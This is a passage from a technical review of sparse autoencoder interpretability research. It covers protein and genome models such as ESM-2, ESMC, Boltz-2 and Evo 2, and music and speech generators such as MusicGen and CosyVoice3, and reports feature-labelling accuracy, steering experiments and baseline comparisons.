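Model size mattered much more than SAE design. Domains account for 123 of the 138 concepts that the TopK SAE added on the larger model. The larger model may represent more domains, or represent them in a form that an SAE finds more easily. Even in the larger model, few short motifs had a matching feature.

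The results for the 8M model are lower than Simon and Zou's 143 concepts out of 433, although the dictionaries here are twice as large. The two studies used different lists of concepts and different SAEs. Simon and Zou also selected their SAEs for agreement with Swiss-Prot, which probably raised their score.

The 3B model provides the input for ESMFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure, so Parsan and colleagues could test whether the SAE preserves the information ESMFold uses. They removed the input from every layer except the last and replaced that layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions. On 17 test proteins, the average error in atom positions was 3.2 ångströms (0.32 nanometres), compared with 2.9 for the original activations and 15.1 with no input from any layer.

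Parsan and colleagues then steered a feature associated with hydrophobic (water-repelling) residues while ESMFold predicted the structure of myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. Lowering the feature increased the predicted surface area exposed to water by 31.5% and left the overall shape largely intact. The exposed area increased even when ESMFold received the correct amino acid sequence, so the change came at least partly from the altered activations. This shows that ESMFold uses the information about hydrophobicity when it predicts structure. It doesn't provide a design for a new protein, because real myoglobin with the same sequence would fold as before. They acknowledge that a supervised linear probe might produce the same effect.

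### Using annotations during training

Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, use annotations to train the SAE instead of only comparing them with its features afterwards. They assign some features to chosen concepts in advance and leave the rest free, much as EraseSAE does for video. Inside the SAE, a linear classifier learns to predict from the activation vector whether each concept is present. The assigned feature uses the same weights as the classifier, apart from a scaling factor:

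feature weights = eʳ × classifier weights

Training can adjust r to improve the reconstruction, but the reconstruction loss can't change the classifier's weights. This keeps the feature tied to its concept. When the researchers removed this restriction, reconstruction improved slightly but the features predicted concepts much less well. If the classifier gives a concept a probability above 50%, the SAE raises the assigned feature to at least the average activation of the free features, so that it contributes to the reconstruction.

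Another part of the loss encodes known relationships between concepts, such as iron binding being a kind of metal binding. Many of these concepts come from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for protein functions.

On ESM-2 with 15 billion parameters, ProtSAE predicted protein functions with an average AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.57 for a TopK SAE and 0.75 for a linear probe on the original activations. The linear probe did better on AUPR, which is more sensitive to errors on rare functions, scoring 0.52 against ProtSAE's 0.49. The advantage over ordinary SAEs is unsurprising because ProtSAE learned its features from annotations. The mixed results against the linear probe are more informative because ProtSAE's features are themselves based on linear classifiers.

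Liu and colleagues also hid half of the residues in seven proteins and steered ESM-2 as it filled them in. The steered proteins had predicted structures closer to those of natural proteins with the intended function than unsteered proteins did. One resembled a natural protein that represses genes, although the two shared only 30% of their sequence. A similar predicted structure makes the function plausible but doesn't establish it.

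### Features for pairs of residues

Some structure predictors also keep an activation vector for every pair of tokens. A chain of 300 residues has 90,000 pairs, so an ordinary SAE would produce too many activations to manage. *PairSAE* (Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem for Boltz-2, a co-folding model, which predicts how a protein folds together with the molecules bound to it.

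They first compress all the pair vectors into a short summary of each token's role in its pairs. The SAE receives this summary along with the token's own activation vector, and its features must reconstruct both kinds of vector. For tokens i and j, the reconstructed pair vector is

ẑᵢⱼ = R hᵢ + C hⱼ + b

where h contains each token's feature activations, R and C are learned matrices, and b is an offset. Researchers can then read features one token at a time, as in a language model. But each pair vector is a sum of separate contributions from two tokens. The difference between ẑᵢⱼ and ẑᵢₖ is C(hⱼ − hₖ), whichever token i is. The formula therefore can't fully represent a relationship specific to one pair, such as residue 10 touching residue 80 but not residue 90, while residue 20 does the reverse.

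The features nevertheless matched many annotations from UniProt. At the earlier of two layers, 29% of concepts had a feature with an F1 of at least 0.5 when Migliorini and colleagues counted sensitivity by token, and 53% when they counted it by complex (a protein with its bound molecules). For neurons in the last layer of a medium-sized ESM-2 model, the figures were 0.8% and 20%. This baseline uses neurons from a different model, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from the SAE, Boltz-2 or the pair vectors.

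Migliorini and colleagues also used 291 of the 16,384 features to predict Boltz-2's estimates of how tightly a molecule will bind. The features explained 53% of the variation in these estimates, which are not laboratory measurements. Most of the ten most influential features at each layer were active on the bound molecule, not the protein. The researchers could not label these features because such molecules have few annotations.

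### A dictionary with a description for every feature

In 2026, the research organisation Biohub released SAEs for ESMC, a newer family of protein models. The most closely studied dictionary has 16,384 features, with 64 active on each residue, and comes from layer 60 of the 80-layer, 6-billion-parameter model. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* calls the feature labels "agent-generated", and Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) specify in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* that several GPT-5 agents wrote them. The largest categories are structural motifs (3,096 features), binding sites for other molecules (2,984) and domains (2,254). The ESM Atlas, a searchable map of 6.8 billion proteins, is based on these features.

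A feature can have a description without having passed a test. *RumiFold* (2026) trained a dictionary of the same size on ESMC activations and compared it with Swiss-Prot annotations, and 21.3% of the active features met its labelling rule. In the paper's own protein model, the figure was 13.7%, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. Coverage of functional sites was also low, with dedicated features in the ESMC dictionary for only 17 of 141 binding-site concepts and 7 of 69 active-site concepts.

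A single description of a feature may also be too coarse. An interactive page by Goodfire plots the residues that most strongly activate each of 24 features from Biohub's dictionary, and a feature's residues often form distinct groups. For one feature, 30% of the annotated residues in one group belong to a domain of unknown function, compared with 0.7% in the other groups.

Hu and colleagues tested whether the SAE features can identify which reaction an enzyme carries out, using 4,868 microbial enzymes in 161 classes. They compared classifiers trained on the features with BLASTp, a standard tool that finds the most similar known protein.

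| Method | Correct class | Correct class among top five |
|---|---|---|
| Short sequence fragments | 57.3% | 68.8% |
| BLASTp | 80.5% | 82.7% |
| SAE features, active or not | 78.9% | 88.5% |
| SAE features with activation strengths | 85.6% | 90.5% |

BLASTp found no similar protein for 123 of the 974 test enzymes. If its overall accuracy counts these as errors, it was right about 92% of the time when it did find one. The SAE features would therefore be most useful where BLASTp finds nothing. For those 123 enzymes, the classifier ranked the correct class in its top five 62% of the time, using only which features were active. This shows that the features contain information about enzymes, but the comparison doesn't include a classifier trained on ESMC's original activations, so it doesn't show that an SAE is needed to extract that information.

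### Genome features in Evo 2

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes Evo 2, a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA. Its SAE features respond to the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it removes, to sites where gene-regulating proteins attach, and to elements of protein structure. Evo 2 receives only DNA, so the features for protein structure suggest that it has learned something about the proteins that genes encode.

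One feature, number 19,746, responds to prophages, which are viral sequences inserted into bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested this feature on other genomes. It marked prophages cleanly in some, but in others it was noisy or active outside prophages. After a clustering step, its predictions had an average Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.636, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. An ordinary classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680. A score of 0.636 is impressive for a single feature that the SAE learned without prophage labels, but someone who only wants to find prophages would still choose the classifier, as would someone who only wants to detect harmful requests to a language model.

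### Unmatched features and laboratory evidence

Scoring features against a database favors known biology. A feature that tracks an unknown type of binding site gets the same low score as one that responds to noise, and a feature that finds unrecorded cases of a known concept loses specificity. An SAE chosen for its agreement with Swiss-Prot, as in InterPLM, may therefore be worse at finding new biology. This matters because discovery is one of the main reasons for studying these models. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) hope that features will reveal new biology as well as explain the models.

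Checking whether features recur in another model is one way to separate possible discoveries from noise. *Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models* compares ESM-2 with ESM-3, which also processes structural information, and finds that 78% of features correspond, compared with 14% expected by chance. This makes it less likely that most features are accidents of one training run. But a feature that only detects glycine would probably recur too, since Simon and Zou found amino-acid features even in a model with shuffled weights.

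Laboratory measurements provide evidence that doesn't depend on existing annotations. In deep mutational scanning, researchers make many variants of a protein and measure how well each one works. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares these measurements with changes in features that match annotations such as "ATP binding site". Variants that silenced one of these features at more positions tended to lose more function. The SAE was not trained on the measurements, so this supports the idea that the features track something biologically important. But protein language models already predict the effects of variants well, so the features may only make information already in the model easier to read.

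These measurements test known concepts. To test a new one, researchers could change the residues a feature marks and see whether the protein loses the predicted function, or make a protein found through the feature and check what it does. In Benchling's *Behind the Model*, Salvatore Candido, who led the work on ESMC, gives gene-editing systems as an example of what scientists might find through the ESM Atlas. Hu and colleagues list 169,859 groups of possible unknown enzymes that have yet to be tested experimentally, but they selected these by keywords in domain annotations, not by SAE features. The same Biohub release included proteins designed to bind to five disease targets, and Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target* (2026) reports that laboratory tests confirmed the binding. The structure predictor ESMFold2 generated those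 proteins, so the binding results aren't evidence about any particular feature.

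## Features in music and speech generators

Anyone can judge a recording by ear, unlike a protein sequence, but listening is slow. Singh, Cherep and Maes calculate in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) that playing ten ten-second clips for each of 655 features would take about 18 hours. So researchers still rely on automatic labels, and their choice of labels depends partly on where in the generator they train the SAE.

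### Two places for the SAE

Most music and speech generators pair a compressor, such as EnCodec, with a transformer or diffusion model that generates the compressed audio. Researchers can train an SAE on either part.

In the transformer's residual stream, features can reflect anything the model computes to predict the next audio token, including how it uses the text prompt. Steering these features changes what the model generates next. But each token covers only 20 to 40 milliseconds of sound, so a listener learns almost nothing about a feature from hearing a token on which it is active.

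Features in the compressor's latent describe the sound itself, and researchers can use them to follow a property of the sound through a diffusion process. The compressor never receives the prompt and doesn't help choose the notes, so a latent feature for high pitch indicates that the sound is high but doesn't reveal why the generator made it high.

Some compressors also suit SAEs better than others. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the speech models Whisper and HuBERT, which are not generators, but left out the compressor EnCodec because its features were not sparse enough. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) did train SAEs on EnCodec, and 55% to 95% of the features were inactive at a time. Even at 95%, a dictionary of 16,384 features would have about 800 active at once,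 far more than is usual for a language model. With another compressor, WavTokenizer, over 99% were inactive.

### Musical features in MusicGen

Singh and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of MusicGen, a transformer that predicts EnCodec tokens. They studied five layers in each of two versions of the model, one small and one large, using two dictionary sizes and two values of k. The data were about 160,000 clips, most about ten seconds long. They gave the model no text prompts, so the features show how MusicGen represents music but not how it follows instructions.

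They kept a feature only if it was active in 1% to 25% of the test clips. This left 4,697 features, half of them from a single SAE on the second layer of the large model. No SAE on the small model had more than 59 features left.

These counts depend heavily on the filter, which treats a feature as active in a clip if it is active on even one token. A ten-second clip has about 500 tokens, so a feature active on a random one in a thousand tokens would appear in about 39% of clips, and the filter would discard it as too common. Real features are active on clusters of tokens, so the effect is smaller, but the filter may still remove some selective ones. It also removes features that appear in too few clips, such as those for rare instruments or styles.

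To label a feature, the researchers took the ten clips with the highest average activation. They got one set of labels from Gemini Flash 1.5, a model that accepts audio, and another from Essentia, a collection of classifiers for properties such as genre, mood and instrument. They used CLAP, an audio counterpart of CLIP, to measure how well each label matched the clips. Essentia's labels matched better, and the 80 people in a listening test were more confident in them (3.96 out of 5, against 3.19 for Gemini's). But these checks used only clips that activate the feature, so they can't show whether a label is too broad.

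Some features matched established musical concepts, including taiko drums, hardstyle techno, baroque harpsichord and rock guitar solos. Others were easy to hear but had no standard name:

- assorted electronic beeps and glitches
- a single sustained note on any instrument
- bell-like sounds that waver
- the stiff, computer-played piano of romantic pop ballads

Singh and colleagues regard the second group as a reason to use SAEs instead of probes. They selected and labelled these eight examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common either kind is.

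Music theory allows a stricter test of some labels, because raising a recording by one semitone turns a C major chord into a C sharp major chord. Lin and Xia (2026), in *From Isolated Feature to Orbits*, applied this test to MuQ and MusicFM, two models that analyse music instead of generating it. They trained three SAEs on the same recordings at neighbouring pitches and made them use the same feature numbers. They then tracked which feature replaces which as the pitch rises, and found rings of 12 features, one for each major chord, and similar rings for minor chords. Once a person labels one feature in a ring, the order gives the labels of the other eleven.

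A less expected ring in MuQ has features that respond to the chord on the fourth note of the current major scale, such as F in the key of C, and so indicate the key. Identifying chords from MuQ's chord rings requires only a few labelled examples. With known chord boundaries, this method correctly identified major and minor chords in pop songs 79% of the time, compared with 81% for a supervised linear probe.

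### Steering music

Singh and colleagues steered MusicGen by giving it the prompt "Simple melody" and adding one feature's direction, scaled to that feature's highest activation. They counted an attempt as successful if the result was more similar to the feature's ten clips, as measured by CLAP, than the unsteered music was. Steering succeeded for 268 of 1,071 features overall, with rates from 15% to 35% depending on the SAE.

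The paper treats this as evidence for the modest claim that steerable features exist. But it is a poor success rate, well below the 50% that random changes in similarity would give. Steering at full strength may often have damaged the music, making it less like any real recording.

Ten people then took a listening test on the 50 features that had steered best. In each trial, they heard a clip representing one feature and chose which of three versions matched it: unsteered, steered with the feature, or steered with a random direction of the same length. They chose the version steered with the feature in 66 of 100 trials and each of the others in 17. The random-direction control shows that listeners were not just picking whichever version had changed. However, the result applies only to the most steerable features.

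Singh and colleagues did not compare their features with directions learned from labelled data. *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* (2025) describes such directions for the same model. They were learned from synthetic examples of tempo, scales, chords and other elements of music theory.

Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026), in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, directly compared steering methods on ACE-Step, which generates music by diffusion. They first located the layers where the prompt takes effect by giving one attention layer a prompt for, say, a violin and the others a prompt for a trumpet, then checking whether a violin appeared. Two of the 24 layers had most of the control. They then steered nine concepts, including piano, female vocals and tempo, and scored each method by how much of the concept it added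 for a given amount of change to the rest of the music.

In those two layers, SAE features scored 0.118 and difference in means scored 0.104. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.02, so the SAE's lead is not reliable. Difference in means applied to all layers scored only 0.075, so the choice of layers mattered more than the choice between these two methods. When 32 listeners rated how smoothly each method added the concept, difference in means scored slightly higher, at 3.32 out of 5 against 3.22 for the SAE.

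### Pitch, timbre and loudness as labels

Paek and colleagues used measured acoustic properties instead of written labels to interpret features. They argue that a single frame of a compressor's latent has no clear meaning to a listener, and that current audio models can't describe features as reliably as language models describe text features. They used ordinary signal-processing tools and a pitch detector to measure pitch, loudness and brightness (a simple stand-in for timbre) in about 31 hours of recordings. They divided pitch into 66 classes and the other two properties into 20 each, then trained linear classifiers to predict the class from the SAE's feature activations.

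The classifiers identified pitch with 75% to 87% accuracy, depending on the compressor and the SAE. For loudness, accuracy was 56% to 63% with EnCodec and 17% to 49% with the other two compressors. For timbre, it was 17% to 46%.

These labels don't depend on a model's ability to interpret audio, but each classifier combines many features, so an accurate classifier doesn't show that any single feature represents a pitch. The method also can't find properties that nobody has thought to measure. Paek and colleagues report no classifier trained on the original latents, so the results don't show that the SAE made the properties easier to read.

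One of the compressors belongs to DiffRhythm, a diffusion model for whole songs. The researchers generated music for 500 prompts in 32 steps and applied the SAE and the classifiers to the latent at every step. For each class, they calculated

progress = |current value − first value| / |final value − first value|

where the value is the classifier's average probability for the class over the whole piece. If the probability of middle C starts at 0.02, ends at 0.10 and is currently 0.08, progress is 0.75. Averaged over classes, pitch settled first, at around step 21. Timbre came next, and loudness was still changing at the end.

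This resembles image generation, where the layout settles before the texture. But the latent is still partly noise at the intermediate steps, and a property would appear to settle sooner if its classifier handled noise well. Pitch had the most accurate classifier, so the order could partly reflect differences between the classifiers. Changing the pitch at different steps and listening to the results would test more directly when pitch settles in DiffRhythm.

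### Text, audio and mixed features in a speech model

Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) studied the text-to-speech model CosyVoice3 in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*. The model uses the same transformer to read instructions and a transcript and then to generate 25 speech tokens per second. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 16,384 features on several layers and classified each feature by its 20 strongest activations. A feature counts as audio if at least 80% of these are on speech tokens, as text if at most 20% are, and otherwise as mixed.

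| Layer | Text | Mixed | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 12.3% | 42.6% | 45.1% |
| 20 | 21.6% | 4.1% | 74.3% |
| 23 (last) | 83.1% | 2.6% | 14.3% |

Mixed features peaked at 47.3% in layer 12. Koriagin and colleagues think the middle layers combine text with sound and the later ones prepare the speech. The layer 0 result is a reason for caution, because attention has not yet moved any information between tokens there, so a mixed feature can only reflect similarities between text and speech embeddings. The jump in the last layer is also uncertain. The sequences recorded there were much shorter and mostly text, although a transformer has the same number of positions at every layer, so the way the researchers collected the data may explain part of the jump.

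Gemini 3.0 Pro labelled each feature from its five strongest activations. For text features, its input was passages with the active token marked; for audio features, it was one-second clips centred on the active token; and for mixed features, it was both. In a variant of detection scoring, Gemini then rated from 0 to 10 how well the label fitted weaker examples of the same feature and examples of other features.

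The researchers summarised the ratings by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same measure as the AUC used earlier for probes. Here it is the probability that a random example of the feature is rated higher than a random example of another feature, with ties counting as half. If two examples of the feature are rated 8 and 4, and two examples of other features are rated 5 and 1, the feature's example is rated higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5.

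For 668 features of each type in layer 20, the average was 0.921 for text, 0.653 for audio and 0.558 for mixed features. The order was the same in the other layers tested.

### Weak features or a weak listener

Part of this gap probably comes from Gemini's difficulty in identifying the relevant sound. A marked word is unambiguous, but an active speech token lasts 40 milliseconds in the middle of a one-second clip, and Gemini has to work out which sound matters. It can recognise some of these sounds, since the labels for /k/ and "ing" both scored a perfect 1, but nobody tested how well it recognises such short sounds in general.

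Text and speech features also differ. Many text features respond to one word or part of a word, such as "British" in a description of an accent, and single-token features are the easiest kind to label, even in a random language model. The SAE also reconstructed speech positions less accurately than text positions in layer 20, by 0.08 in explained variance. Many mixed features looked polysemantic to the researchers, and even a good listener can't describe a polysemantic feature well in one sentence.

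Probes provide some evidence that doesn't involve Gemini. A linear probe on layer 20's activation vectors separated laughter from neutral speech perfectly, but a probe on the single most useful SAE feature had an AUROC of only 0.695. Layer 20 therefore contained information about laughter, but no single feature captured it well in this test. In layer 16, the best single feature reached an AUROC of 0.929. Human ratings of the same clips would help separate the two explanations. A program that marks where each speech sound begins and ends would also help, by providing an independent check as Unicode does for the Arabic-script feature.

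Gemini both wrote and scored the labels, so its mistakes could also raise the scores. The steering results avoid this problem because other models judged the speech. Strengthening a laughter feature raised the estimated probability of laughter from 0.015 to 0.791. Steering another feature in one direction raised the probability that the voice was male from 0.629 to 0.944, and steering it in the other lowered the probability to 0.063. A third feature could slow speech, lengthening it from about 4 seconds to 10.6, or shorten it to 2.8 seconds. These effects are large across 40 voices and ten texts, although Koriagin and colleagues report no comparison with random features.

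### Emotion in synthetic speech

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, include that comparison. They generated 56,000 utterances with the speech model IndexTTS2, covering every combination of 400 texts, 20 voices and seven emotions, and trained an SAE with 4,096 features on one layer. To find features for anger, they compared angry and neutral versions of the same sentence in the same voice:

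score = share of angry sentences with the feature active − share of neutral sentences with it active

The six best features for anger all scored 1, meaning each was active in every angry sentence and in no neutral one. Happiness and sadness had different sets of six. An SAE with 10,240 features reconstructed the activations better but spread each emotion over more features, much like feature splitting in language models.

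Steering one emotion-related feature raised the average pitch by 23 hertz and made the voice louder without significantly changing its speed. To produce full emotions, the researchers steered all six features together, then compared the results with those from difference-in-means steering and from steering six random features from the same SAE. They used an emotion-recognition model to measure how closely the speech resembled real emotional recordings, and 20 people rated its emotion and naturalness from 0 to 5.

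| Method | Similarity to anger | Similarity to happiness | Similarity to sadness | Emotion, human rating | Naturalness, human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected features | 0.912 | 0.885 | 0.880 | 3.22 | 3.49 |
| Difference in means | 0.910 | 0.879 | 0.876 | 3.10 | 3.38 |
| Random features | 0.892 | 0.813 | 0.858 | 1.82 | 3.22 |

Listeners heard a clear difference between selected and random features, which the similarity scores mostly understate. These scores look unreliable for anger in particular, where features chosen by activation strength scored 0.822, lower than random ones. The selected features have a small advantage over difference in means on every measure.

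The SAE's advantage was larger under strong steering, where a speech recogniser got 0.57% of words wrong with the SAE and 2.86% with difference in means. This result favours the SAE only if both methods changed the activations by similar amounts, because a longer steering vector degrades the speech more at the same strength setting.

### Random and simpler baselines

The studies of generators differ in what they compare SAEs with:

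| Study | Random comparison | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Random directions, in the listening test | None |
| Staniszewski and colleagues | None in the main comparison | Difference in means, prompt changes and others |
| Paek and colleagues | None | None |
| Koriagin and colleagues | None | Linear probes, for detection only |
| Du and colleagues | Random features from the same SAE | Difference in means |

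None of these comparisons uses an SAE trained on a generator with random weights. As with text, random layers might preserve enough of each token's embedding for an SAE to find a feature for bell-like sounds or for /k/. A feature for the key of a piece would be harder to explain this way, because a single 20-millisecond token is too short to establish a key.
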